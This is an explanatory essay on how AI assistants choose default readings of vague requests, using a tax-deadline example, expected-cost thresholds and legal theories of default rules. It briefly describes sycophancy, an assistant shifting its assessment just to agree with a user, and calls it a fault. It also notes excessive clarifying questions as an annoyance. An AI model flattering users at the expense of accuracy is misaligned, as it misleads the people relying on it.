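# How an AI assistant should read vague requests by default: for most users, for the individual, or by asking

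## What is a default reading, and why is choosing one a policy?

People often send AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude vague requests, which leave open something the answer depends on. Each specific meaning a request could have is a reading, and the default reading is the one the assistant acts on when nothing in the request shows which one the user meant. Every assistant has defaults because it has to reply somehow, including some that nobody at the company deliberately chose. Since one model replies to a very large number of people, a default affects everyone who writes the same words.

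Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant "When is my tax return due?" on the same day in January, and 600 of them live in the United States, 150 in the United Kingdom, 100 in Canada, 100 in Australia and 50 elsewhere. The actual deadlines are 15 April for most individuals in the US, 31 January for people who file online in the UK, 30 April in Canada, and 31 October for Australians who lodge their own return. If the assistant answers "15 April" to everyone, it misreads 400 people, compared with 850 if it answers "31 January".

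A misreading happens when the assistant acts on a reading the user did not mean, and it can be hard to notice. 15 April looks plausible to someone in Manchester, who may not learn of the mistake until a penalty notice arrives. A Canadian who believes the date will just file two weeks early. Listing all four deadlines still fails the 50 people who live elsewhere, and everyone else has to find the one that applies to them. Asking "Which country?" avoids misreading anyone on that point, but all 1,000 people have to write again to get a date.

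### Where the vagueness comes from

The tax request is vague in three ways. Officially, a "return" is a form, but many people use the word for the refund, and some of the 1,000 want to know when their money will arrive. The country is also missing. Finally, it is unclear what would count as a good answer, because some people want only a date, while others would be annoyed to find out later that they could have asked for an extension.

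These sources of vagueness also occur separately. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants". That could be a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. Another user wants help with a Valentine's Day card for her husband. The words in that request are unambiguous, but the assistant does not know whether the card should be funny or romantic, or anything about the husband.

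*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude, gives examples of reading a request too literally or too liberally. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several words, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want the content changed, so heavy edits would be too liberal. The document also describes "background desiderata", which are standards a user holds without stating them, such as the expectation that a programmer's code will stay in the same programming language. Users might not mention these even if someone asked them to spell out their goals, so such standards are harder to learn through a clarifying question than a fact like which country the user lives in.

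### Meaning and values

What people mean is separate from what they value. A thousand people could ask "Is inheritance tax fair?" and all mean the same thing, but disagree about the answer. Research on pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make one AI system serve people with different values and preferences, has to deal with such disagreements.

Users have the final say on what they meant, but not on whether their opinions are right. If a user replies "I meant the UK", an assistant that changes the deadline it gave is correcting a misreading, because nobody knows better than she does what she meant. If she replies "I think inheritance tax is theft", the assistant learns her opinion, but that doesn't settle whether the tax is fair. Changing its assessment only to agree with her would be sycophantic, which means flattering or agreeing with someone at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI draws a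 similar line when it tells its models that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question.

The two kinds of disagreement sometimes overlap. "Write a balanced summary of the inheritance tax debate" leaves open what counts as balanced, and people's idea of balance tends to depend on their politics. Choosing a reading of such a request means taking some position on values.

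### Whose meanings count

The intent distribution of a request gives the share of people sending it who mean each of its readings. It is written p(r | x, P), where x is the request, r is a reading and P is the group of people whose meanings count. The shares add up to 1. In the invented example, ignoring the people who want their refund, p is 0.60 for the American deadline, 0.15 for the British one and 0.10 each for the Canadian and Australian ones. The remaining 0.05 is spread over other countries.

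The most likely reading depends on P, the reference population. The American deadline may well be the most common meaning among everyone who uses the assistant, but it certainly isn't among people who use the help page of an Australian accounting firm. The date matters too, because the distribution covers only the people who send the request. By late October, most Americans have already filed, while Australians are days from their deadline. Australians could then be the largest group asking, even on a service where they are a small share of users, and an assistant that estimated the intent distribution from its overall user numbers would miss this.

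A minority user is someone whose meaning differs from the most common one for a given request. The term applies only to that request, and a minority user need not belong to a demographic minority. An American living in Paris, who automatically gets until 15 June to file, is a minority user of the tax question whatever her ethnicity, religion or income. So is the man in Ohio who wants to know about his refund. A recent immigrant to Ohio who files an ordinary return in April is in the majority for this question, though he may be a minority user when he later asks about a public holiday. The two kinds of minority overlap for some requests. People who celebrate the Lunar New Year will often be minority users when they ask an English-language assistant how long it is until New Year. If the default repeatedly misreads the same people, that raises a question of fairness that a single misreading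 does not.

### Three policies

An assistant can handle vague requests with a population default, giving everyone the reading that best suits the user population, which is usually the most common one. Everyone who asks about the tax return gets the answer "15 April". The assistant needs only an estimate of the intent distribution, with no information about the individual. The results are also predictable, since two people who ask the same question get the same date. But the assistant misunderstands the same people each time, because they are in the minority.

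A personalized reading starts from evidence about the particular user. She may have mentioned HMRC, the British tax authority, three messages earlier or set her region to the UK, or the assistant may have stored a note from a past conversation. In OpenAI's example about the Giants, an assistant whose memory shows that the user is a San Francisco fan may go straight to the San Francisco roster. Such evidence varies widely in quality. A user chooses her region setting, but she doesn't use British spelling to tell the assistant where she is from, and people in many countries use it. Askell and colleagues warn Claude against unfounded assumptions about a user's age from "indirect or inconclusive information", and the same caution seems to apply to nationality. An assistant that personalizes still needs a default, because it will often have no evidence about the user.

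Under explicit deference, the assistant leaves the choice of reading to the user. It can ask a clarifying question, state its assumption ("If you file in the US, it's 15 April") or give an answer that covers several readings. A question delays the answer, while a stated assumption adds a few words but only helps a user who reads them. Askell and colleagues illustrate the third option with a business that has told Claude to respond only in formal English and a customer who writes in French. The business may have meant "be formal" without thinking of French speakers, or it may have meant "English only". They suggest that Claude might reply formally in both languages if nothing else in the instructions helps.

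Assistants can combine the policies by answering on a default reading and stating the assumption behind it. For example, if a user asks about popular colleges in "Rochester", OpenAI's model should list those in Rochester, New York, and add that the user can say if they meant a different Rochester.

### The policy argument

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, argues that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people with different needs write to it. In a passage on intentions and context, Askell and colleagues imagine 1,000 different users sending Claude the message, "What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?" A few might want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or want to know which chemicals to keep apart. The information is easy to find and useful for safety, so Claude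 can explain which chemicals not to mix and why.

A default reading is a policy because it applies to everyone who sends the model the same text and context. Suppose one person in Ohio and one in Leeds send the tax question from new accounts, with no history or location attached. The model receives identical text from both, so any rule for turning that text into a reply treats them alike. Models usually produce replies with some randomness, so the two people might see different dates, but the odds of getting each date are the same for both. A clerk in a Leeds tax office can safely assume that her callers are British, and when she is wrong, the mistake affects only her own callers. A model that makes the equivalent assumption repeats the mistake for every person in the same situation.

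The passage considers how bad each kind of mistake would be as well as how many people mean what, so it does not recommend simply going with the majority. Askell and colleagues write that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. The argument also gives no reason to prefer a population default to the alternatives, since asking everyone for their country is a policy too, and so is "use the region setting if there is one, otherwise ask".

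The passage is mainly about borderline requests, where the worry is misuse, rather than ordinary vague ones. People who ask the chemicals question all want roughly the same information but would use it differently, whereas people who ask the tax question want different information. A wrong guess about chemicals may hurt a third party, while a wrong guess about tax mostly hurts the user. Asking about purpose also helps little if a person with bad intentions will lie, but people who left out their country have every reason to supply it. Applying the thought experiment to vague requests therefore extends the text, but it does so naturally, because in both cases many people send the same message and receive the same reply.

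The constitution gives more direct guidance for ordinary requests. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". Askell and colleagues also list asking more clarifying questions than necessary, on simple tasks that Claude carries out for the user, among the habits that make it annoying. They do not say how to recognize genuine ambiguity, so it is unclear whether the tax question counts as ambiguous when 60 percent of senders are in one country, or when 95 percent are.

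### OpenAI's guidance, and what both documents leave open

OpenAI treats the same problem mostly as a trade-off within one conversation. The *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. The assistant should first try to fill the gap from context or from sources it can look up. It should then typically attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear to attempt. Instead of asking a trivial question, it should often make an assumption that the user can correct. It should be much readier to check before an irreversible step, such as sending a text message that could go to an ex instead of a spouse. These instructions are a "guideline", the lowest of OpenAI's levels of instruction, so even implicit cues from the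 user or the context can override them.

OpenAI has since revised the document twice, on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Neither summary of changes mentions the guidance on assumptions and questions, though both revisions included small edits that could have changed it.

OpenAI's examples show how much is left to judgment. "Rochester" and "the giants" are both names that several things share, yet OpenAI marks it as a violation to ask which Rochester the user means, and also to guess which Giants the user means without any context. One possible reason is that people asking about Rochester mostly mean the one in New York, while people asking about the Giants are more evenly split. OpenAI does not give this reason or publish figures for either request.

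Using figures would also require deciding whom to count, and the two companies differ on this. Askell and colleagues have Claude imagine "all the people plausibly sending this message" in a given context, so the reference population changes with the setting. They say, for instance, that when a business has supplied no instructions, Claude is probably talking to a developer who is testing it. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an "average, reasonable human being". That works as a guide to goals, since nearly everyone wants to avoid a late-filing penalty, but it helps much less with facts about a person's situation. There is no average tax authority, for example, and an assistant that assumes the user lives in the world's most populous country will give 600 Americans the deadline for India.

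"The people plausibly sending this message" can be counted in more than one way. An accountant who asks the same question for forty clients is one person sending forty messages, and Askell and colleagues do not say whether to count people or messages. They also do not say whether the senders are the people who use Claude today or those who might. This matters in countries where Claude has few users so far, because a default drawn from current users would be wrong for people there.

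## How can the options be compared on expected cost?

To choose between the options, an assistant needs to know how bad a misreading would be and how much trouble a question would cause, even if it knows the exact distribution of intents behind a request. A default that is wrong for 40 percent of users might be fine for a film recommendation but not for a tax deadline. One way to combine these considerations is to calculate each policy's expected cost by multiplying the cost of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

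### The asking threshold

Suppose a share p of the people who send a request mean its most common reading. An assistant that acts on that reading misreads everyone else, a share of 1 − p. If each misreading costs the user L, the average cost is (1 − p)L per user. A clarifying question costs every user c in time and annoyance, but the assistant then misreads nobody. Asking is cheaper when

(1 − p)L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L.

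The asking threshold is 1 − c/L. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the units don't matter. If a misreading is ten times as bad as a question, the assistant should ask whenever fewer than 90 percent of users mean the most common reading. If a misreading is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 50 percent.

*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for voice assistants, which may mishear a command or obey one that came from the television. A correct action brings a gain G, a wrong one does harm C, and a question has a cost κ. The assistant should act without asking only if p is at least 1 − κ/(G + C). A misread user misses the gain and suffers the harm, so G + C corresponds to L. The harm is greater when an action is harder to undo, so an assistant needs to be surer before making a payment than before playing a song.

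### The tax question in numbers

In the tax example, 600 of the 1,000 people asking meant the American deadline. This comparison assigns hypothetical costs of 10 to a misreading and 1 to a question. The error rates below are also hypothetical.

Under the population default, the assistant assumes everyone means the American deadline and misreads 400 of 1,000 users. At a cost of 10 per misreading, that averages 4.0 per user, while asking everyone for their country costs 1.0 per user. The assistant should therefore ask, because guessing has the lower expected cost only when more than 90 percent of users mean the same deadline, and here only 60 percent do. If 95 percent did, guessing would cost 0.5 per user. This threshold gives one possible meaning to "genuine ambiguity", which Anthropic's constitution leaves undefined, but using it requires figures for the cost of a misreading (L) and the cost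 of asking (c).

Now suppose the assistant infers each user's country from cues such as spelling and region settings. It misreads 5 percent of the Americans and 30 percent of everyone else, perhaps because it has seen fewer examples of how non-Americans write. With 30 Americans and 120 others misread, the average cost is 1.5 per user, or 0.5 among Americans and 3.0 among the rest. This is much lower than the cost of the population default, but personalization would have to misread fewer than 100 people to beat asking.

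The ranking changes if the stakes are lower. Suppose the users are only curious and will check the official date before they file, so a misreading costs 1.5 instead of 10. The population default then costs 0.6 per user, less than the 1.0 for asking, even though it still misreads 400 people.

These results rest on strong assumptions, including that every misreading is equally bad and that the question fully resolves the matter. A man who wants to know about his refund will get a useless date however clearly he answers "Which country?", and Latif and colleagues point out that users also mishear questions or answer them vaguely. If a question works only 80 percent of the time, and the assistant otherwise falls back on the American deadline, asking costs 1.8 per user in the example with higher stakes (1.0 for the question plus a fifth of the 4.0 that guessing costs), which is more than personalization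 costs. More generally, if a question succeeds with probability q, asking is worthwhile only when p is below 1 − c/(qL).

### Stating the assumption

An assistant can also answer "If you file in the US, it's 15 April" and let users correct it. Suppose a correction costs 2, because the user has to read an answer that doesn't apply and then write back. If all 400 misread users notice, the average cost is 0.8. This is slightly better than asking, since the 600 Americans get their date straight away. If only half notice, the cost is 2 for 200 people and the full 10 for the other 200, and the average rises to 2.4.

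Stating the assumption therefore beats asking only if at least 376 of the 400, or 94 percent, notice. This threshold leaves out the cost of reading the extra words. If reading them added 0.2 to each user's cost, the advantage would disappear even if everyone noticed.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this comparison, weighing a question now against a possible correction later. It asked less often when users could correct its answers. In the main version of the test, though, the users were simulated by a language model that was given the intended meaning and corrected answers that missed it. This is close to the case where everyone notices a wrong answer, so the result is weaker evidence about people who might not, such as the person in Manchester to whom 15 April looks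 plausible.

Combining policies can work better than using any one of them. If the assistant personalizes its guess and also states it, it misreads 150 people, and if half of them notice the stated guess, the average cost is 0.9. That is less than the average cost of asking. Personalizing alone would not beat asking, and neither would stating an assumption alone if half of users overlooked it.

| Policy (misreading costs 10, question costs 1, correction costs 2) | Average cost per user | Americans | Everyone else |
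|---|---|---|---|
| Population default | 4.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Asking | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Personalized reading | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Population default, assumption stated, all notice | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Population default, assumption stated, half notice | 2.4 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Personalized reading, assumption stated, half notice | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

### When the most common reading is not the cheapest

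So far we have assumed that every misreading has the same cost, but believing a deadline is later than it is does more damage than believing it is earlier. Suppose 90 percent of the people who ask a service about their tax return file in the US and 10 percent file in the UK. An American who believes the deadline is 31 January hurries unnecessarily, at a cost of 1. A British user who believes it is 15 April pays a penalty, at a cost of 20.

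If the assistant tells everyone 15 April, it misreads a tenth of its users at a cost of 20 each, an average of 2.0 per user. If it tells everyone 31 January, it misreads nine tenths at a cost of 1 each, an average of 0.9. The British deadline has the lower expected cost even though only one user in ten means it, and this would hold as long as more than one user in 21 did.

In general, the expected cost of acting on reading r is the sum, over every reading s, of p(s | x, P) × L(r, s). Here L(r, s) is the loss to someone who meant s and got r, and it is zero when the two are the same. The best population default is the reading with the lowest expected cost. An assistant deciding whether to ask should compare the cost of asking with the expected cost of that reading, not of the most common one. In this example, asking has a cost of 1, which is less than the expected cost of using the American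 deadline but more than that of using the British one.

The result shouldn't be taken too literally, because the figure of 1 leaves out the trust an assistant would soon lose if it gave nine out of ten users the wrong date. But a very large loss can outweigh a very small probability, as in Anthropic's guidance on the most dangerous requests.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses a full table of such losses, called a loss matrix, to decide when a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The loss is 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one, while it is 1 for asking about a clear instruction and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is ambiguous, the robot should act when it is more than 5/6 (83 percent) sure that the instruction is clear. If the only doubt is about safety, it should act when it is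 more than 18/19 (95 percent) sure that the instruction is safe, so a single confidence threshold would not suit both cases.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The idea of setting such thresholds for software that guesses what people want is much older than today's assistants. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described it for interfaces in which either the user or the software can take the next step. The paper's example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside the email and calendar software Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. It could then create a tentative appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

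Horvitz started with a choice between acting and doing nothing. This gives four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the software either provides it or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how good it is for the user. As the probability that the user wants the service increases, the expected utility of acting rises in a straight line, while the line for doing nothing usually falls. The threshold for acting is the probability at which the two lines cross.

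Suppose making an appointment is worth 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if she didn't. Doing nothing is worth 1 if she didn't want an appointment and 0.5 if she did, since she can still make it herself. These utilities are also made up. With them, making the appointment has the higher expected utility only if the probability that she wants it is above two thirds.

A third line represents asking. An unnecessary question is usually better than an unwanted action, but asking before taking the right action is usually worse than taking it immediately. If asking is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wants the action, LookOut should do nothing when the probability that they want it is below 40 percent, ask when it is between 40 and 80 percent, and act when it is higher.

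The thresholds depend on the situation. An interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls. When LookOut couldn't identify a specific day, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and let the user finish the task. An assistant that lists several tax deadlines is doing something similar.

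A chat assistant usually has to respond to a request, so the only threshold left is the one between asking and acting. If a correct answer costs nothing, a misreading costs L and a question always costs c, that threshold is again 1 − c/L.

LookOut let users set the utilities or choose the thresholds directly. Horvitz noted that a threshold chosen directly still implies a view of the costs. A company that tells its assistant to ask whenever it is less than 95 percent sure is implicitly treating a misreading as 20 times as bad as a question.

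### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to be if you learn something before making it. For a question, it equals the expected utility of the best action after each possible answer, averaged according to how likely the answers are, minus the expected utility of the best action without asking. Decision theorists developed the concept in the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models by subtracting the cost of the question and having the assistant ask only if the result is positive.

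In the original tax example, asking "Which country?" is worth 4.0 per user because it removes all the losses from guessing. Subtracting the question's cost of 1 leaves 3.0. "Do you file in the US?" is worth less. The 600 Americans say yes and get the right date, but the assistant still has to guess for the other 400. Its best guess is the UK, where 150 of them live, so it misreads the remaining 250, at an average cost of 2.5 per user across all 1,000. The question is therefore worth 1.5 per user, or 0.5 after its cost.

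A question can reduce uncertainty without being useful. If an assistant asks a British user whether she lives in England or Scotland, it learns something about her, but the deadline is the same in both. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what they are eating or what wood the table is made of. The question about the table probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalog.

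Setting aside the burden of asking, the value of information can't be negative for an assistant that uses the answer properly, because it can always keep its original choice. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this result, assuming that the assistant updates its beliefs correctly and has the same actions available before and after the question. A real assistant that misinterprets the reply could give a worse answer than if it had guessed.

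The value of asking also grows with the stakes. Dong and colleagues gave models two guessing tasks with the same penalty per question. Naming the right animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing the right medical condition was worth 10, so a question that helped only a little could be worth asking in the medical task but not in the animal task. They also tested assistants that asked questions until their confidence reached a fixed level, and the best level varied with the penalty. For one model, it fell from 90 percent when the penalty was low to 50 percent when the penalty was ten times as high, which is the direction expected from the asking threshold.

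### Where the costs come from

The options can be compared partly by how much of the user's time they take. *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search* (Aliannejadi, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2021) reports timings from 81 crowdworkers doing search tasks. Answering a clarifying question or choosing a suggested query took 8.3 seconds on average, while writing a query took 29.3. Looking at a result's snippet took 6.3 seconds, and looking at its page took 17.0.

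If a user whose query is misread only has to write it again, these times put the asking threshold at about 72 percent. If she also reads one wrong result first, she loses 52.6 seconds and the threshold rises to about 84 percent. Both thresholds are rough and assume that only time is at stake. The crowdworkers were searching for topics the researchers had chosen, so the times don't reflect the annoyance of someone who wants an answer for herself, or more serious harm such as a tax penalty.

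The cost of a question isn't constant either. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost and acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a fifth question is presumably more irritating than a first. Questions also differ in length. In M R and colleagues' study with 76 people, an assistant trained to ask better questions got 2.81 answers per task on average, compared with 4.90 for the untrained version. Tasks took less time with the trained version, but people read and wrote more words.

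People seem to weigh uncertainty against cost roughly as the model predicts. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. Participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they didn't know the customer's tastes and the list of drinks was long. If the list was short, they tended to recite all of it.

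In a second experiment, participants rated how likely they would be to act on an unclear instruction or ask about it. A wrong guess could mean opening the wrong cabinet or, when the stakes were higher, breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Any uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but going from two possible cabinets to three made no clear difference. Higher stakes raised it by only about 4 points. So people responded to both uncertainty and stakes, but didn't follow the formula closely.

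Tsvilodub and colleagues also point out that there is no obvious common unit for comparing an overlong answer with a broken door, since one wastes time and the other may be irreversible. Derner also acknowledges that the numbers in the loss matrix are preferences, not estimates, so setting L at 10 and c at 1 is already a judgment about what matters to users.

### Adding up losses to different people

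Even if everyone agreed on the costs, an average would not show which users bear them. In *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022) use equations to compare asking before showing results with asking afterward, and they note that the equations describe an average over many users' sessions, not any one person's. The expected-cost model has the same limitation. In the tax example, the population default costs 4.0 per user whether the assistant misreads a different 400 people each time or the same 400 on every question.

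If a question costs everyone 2 instead of 1, perhaps because people are typing on their phones, the personalized reading has a lower average cost than asking, at 1.5. Compared with asking, it lowers the cost by 1.5 for each of the 600 Americans, a total of 900, and raises it by 1.0 for each of the other 400, a total of 400. Personalization comes out ahead on this measure because averaging counts each unit of loss equally, whoever bears it.

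A designer might instead give extra weight to losses among minority users, the worse-served group here. If their losses count w times as much as other people's, asking becomes the better policy once w is above 2.25. A designer who considered only the worst-served group, as is done in some recommender systems, would choose asking whatever the value of w, because that group's loss is 2.0 with asking rather than 3.0. The expected-cost model doesn't determine w, and setting it to 1 is also a moral choice.

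## Is it fair to give everyone the most common reading?

Courts face a similar question when a contract or statute leaves something out. A default rule applies when nobody has specified another term, and lawyers have argued for decades about whether it should match what most people want. Much of that argument also applies to an assistant's default readings, though a misread user is often in a weaker position than someone bound by a contract.

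### How courts fill gaps

A majoritarian default is the term that most parties would have chosen. Porat and Strahilevitz (2014), in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, give the usual economic reason for it. If most people disliked the default, most would have to spend time and money replacing it, and those for whom that took too much time or money would end up with terms they didn't want.

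Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a different kind of rule, the penalty default, in their 1989 article *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. It fills a gap in a contract with a term that at least one party dislikes, which gives that party a reason to speak up beforehand. In American sales law, for example, if a contract for goods leaves out the price, a court will usually supply a reasonable one, but if it leaves out the quantity, the court won't enforce it, which amounts to a quantity of zero. The prospect of having no contract pushes the buyer and seller to state a quantity, which they can do much more cheaply than a court can work one out later.

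Another example is the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers. The court refused to award the mill its lost profits, since the carrier had no reason to foresee them. A miller who would lose a lot from a delay should therefore tell the carrier in advance. Scholars have disagreed about which legal rules, if any, qualify as penalty defaults (Boardman, 2013, *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*).

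An assistant that refused to give any tax deadline until the user named a country would be applying a penalty default, a rule that gets people to supply missing information by giving them a result they don't want. Giving everyone the most common reading has a similar but milder effect, because minority users have to add details that other people can leave out. But a penalty can only draw information out of people who realize it is missing. The miller in Hadley v. Baxendale knew that his mill couldn't run without the crankshaft, whereas someone in Leeds has little reason to think that "tax return" needs explaining.

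### Estimating what people want, or getting them to say

Einer Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, applied these ideas to statutes in two papers. *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge, 2002) argues that when courts can't determine what a statute means, they should choose the interpretation that minimizes the legislature's expected dissatisfaction. This is not always the most likely interpretation. Suppose the legislature may have wanted a narrow, middle or broad meaning, with probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 percent. Its dissatisfaction is 10 units if the court chooses a meaning next to the one it wanted, and 20 if the court chooses the opposite extreme. The expected dissatisfaction is then 9 for the broad meaning (0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 10) and 7 for the middle one (0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 10). Elhauge proves that with three options on a line, the middle one is best if each extreme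 has a probability below one half.

The same arithmetic can apply to an assistant. If 40 percent of the people who ask for a "short" summary want a page, 30 percent want a paragraph and 30 percent want a sentence, a paragraph may be the best default. Fewer people get exactly what they wanted than if everyone got a page, but nobody gets something very far from it. This argument only works when the readings can be ordered along a scale, so it doesn't apply to "the Giants", where there is no middle option between San Francisco's baseball team and New York's football team.

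Elhauge also argues that when a legislature has changed since it passed a statute, courts should generally follow the current legislature's preferences if official action makes them clear. Elhauge thinks even the old legislature would have agreed to this rule, because it would lose some influence over its own statutes later but gain influence over all older statutes while in office. A similar bargain might justify basing a default reading on the people asking now rather than those who were asking when the company last collected data.

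The companion paper, *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge, 2002), is about defaults that courts choose because the legislature is likely to react and so reveal what it wants. Elhauge limits them to cases where the court has only a weak estimate of the legislature's preferences and one default is sufficiently more likely than the others to get a response. An assistant might similarly make its assumption easy to spot, so that the user can correct it. For example, a British user could more easily tell that the assistant had assumed they meant US taxes from "The IRS deadline is 15 April" than from "15 April" alone.

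Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for a default. Elhauge considers letting courts refer unclear questions back to the legislature, and points out that courts would still need a rule for cases where the legislature did nothing. Similarly, an assistant that asks "Which country?" and gets the reply "the usual one" still has to choose a country.

### Sunstein's three options

*Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (Sunstein, 2012) is the closest legal parallel to the three policies. Cass Sunstein, another Harvard law professor, compares ways of choosing settings for pensions, insurance, phones and much else. An impersonal default, like a population default, applies to everyone in a large group unless they opt out. Active choosing makes people decide for themselves, as an assistant does when it asks a clarifying question. A personalized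 default, like a personalized reading, depends on information about the individual or about similar people. Sunstein thinks the choice among the three depends mainly on the burden of making decisions and the harm from errors, which also set the asking threshold.

Impersonal defaults work better than active choosing when the subject is confusing or unfamiliar, people would rather not choose, and they don't differ in ways that matter. Active choosing works better when people differ in those ways, know the subject and want to choose, and whoever would set the default lacks information. Sunstein generally prefers personalized defaults to impersonal ones when people differ in relevant ways. Personalized defaults also have an advantage over active choosing if they are accurate, people can opt out, and the designers are trustworthy, although active choosing teaches people more about their options.

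Under these conditions, an assistant should either ask about the country in the tax example or infer it, because users know where they live and they live in different places. When a freelancer asks for "my profit this year", the assistant could ask whether she wants it on a cash or an accrual basis, which differ in when they count income. But many freelancers wouldn't understand the question, so a sensible default might lead to fewer mistakes.

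Sunstein became slightly more cautious about personalization between the draft and the published article. He wrote in the draft that personalized defaults have "almost all of the advantages of active choosing" if people can trust the designers. *Deciding by Default* (2013), the published version, changes this to "most (not all)" and calls the privacy questions serious.

### The case for personalized defaults

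Porat and Strahilevitz go further than Sunstein and argue that law should become more personalized. Their opening example is what happens to people's property if they die without a will. In studies of people who left wills, 55 percent of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34 percent of married mothers. They therefore suggest that the default could differ for men and women as long as this pattern remains stable, with everyone still free to write a will.

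The gain from such a rule would be modest. Suppose equal numbers of husbands and wives die without a will, their wishes match these percentages, and the only question is whether the spouse should get everything. The best single rule, that the spouse should not get everything, would suit 55.5 percent of people. Separate rules for men and women would suit 60.5 percent. The law would treat people differently by gender to satisfy five more people in every hundred, and it would still be wrong for 45 percent of the men.

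Porat and Strahilevitz describe defaults based on a single trait as imprecise and sometimes morally problematic. They are more hopeful about "granular" defaults, which combine many traits and past behavior. To set these, they propose giving a small group of "guinea pigs" plenty of information and time to choose. Everyone else would get the choices of the guinea pigs most similar to them. An assistant could do something comparable by carefully asking a few users what they meant and applying their answers to similar users, so that only a few people would have to answer questions.

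They consider objections including stereotyping, abuse by merchants, loss of privacy and the possibility that people change, and they accept that some of these are serious. Birnhack (2020), in *Personalized Privacy*, replies that people have a right to decide what happens to data about them, but also suggests that the proposal might help with regulating digital memories. Sunstein would address the privacy problem by letting people actively choose how much privacy they want, then personalizing the other defaults within that limit.

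### Where the comparison with law breaks down

A party to a contract can often read the default term and replace it, but a misread user may never learn that the assistant applied a default. This matters because much of the case for legal defaults rests on the freedom to opt out, and Sunstein's evidence shows that people use it when they have clear preferences. In a British savings plan with an unusually high default contribution of 12 percent of pay, only about a quarter of employees were still contributing at that rate a year later. Most American women change their names when they marry, although the legal default is to keep them. The person in Manchester clearly wants the British deadline, but that preference doesn't protect her if she thinks 15 April is the right date.

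Sunstein argues that people stay with defaults because they put off deciding, assume that someone sensible chose the default for a good reason, and come to see any change from it as a loss. Even so, he suggests that a default rule that 2 percent of people opt out of is probably better than one that 50 percent opt out of. If few users correct an assistant, though, it could also be because few notice its mistakes.

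Another difference is that the user usually meant something definite. Elhauge's rules apply only after interpretation has failed, and sometimes the legislature never considered the issue. But the man in Ohio who asks about his refund knows what he wants to know. Giving him the filing deadline gets a fact wrong, namely what he meant, and that is harder to defend than choosing a term for people who never thought about the issue.

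Some vague requests are like incomplete contracts. The woman who wants a Valentine's Day card may have no view on whether it should be funny or romantic until she sees a draft. Stone (2026) argues in *Democratic Defaults* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that contract defaults should be neutral starting points that help the parties fill the gap together, rather than simply approximations of what they would have decided when they signed. If the parties can't fill the gap, Stone argues, the default should still give a reasonably just result. A first draft of the card could serve the same purpose by giving the user something to react to.

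Contracts also have two sides, and a majoritarian default normally has to account for both. Strahilevitz and Luguri (2019) examine "consumertarian" defaults, which give priority to what consumers want or expect. They surveyed a census-weighted sample of American adults and found that people's expectations and preferences about how companies use their data varied. Default readings should probably be consumertarian too. A company may prefer short answers because they cost less to produce, but that doesn't affect what the user meant.

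### Serving the most people

The simplest argument for the most common reading is that it gives the largest number of people what they asked for. If the assistant has to give everyone the same date, 600 correct answers are better than 150. Nobody's meaning gets extra weight because of who they are, so the rule also treats users equally in one sense.

But counting people ignores how much each person cares. Sunstein imagines that 55 percent of informed people slightly prefer one default, while 45 percent strongly prefer another because their situation is unusual. The second default is probably better. A defender of majority readings can accept this and instead choose the reading with the least expected harm, but harm is much harder to estimate than the number of people who mean each thing.

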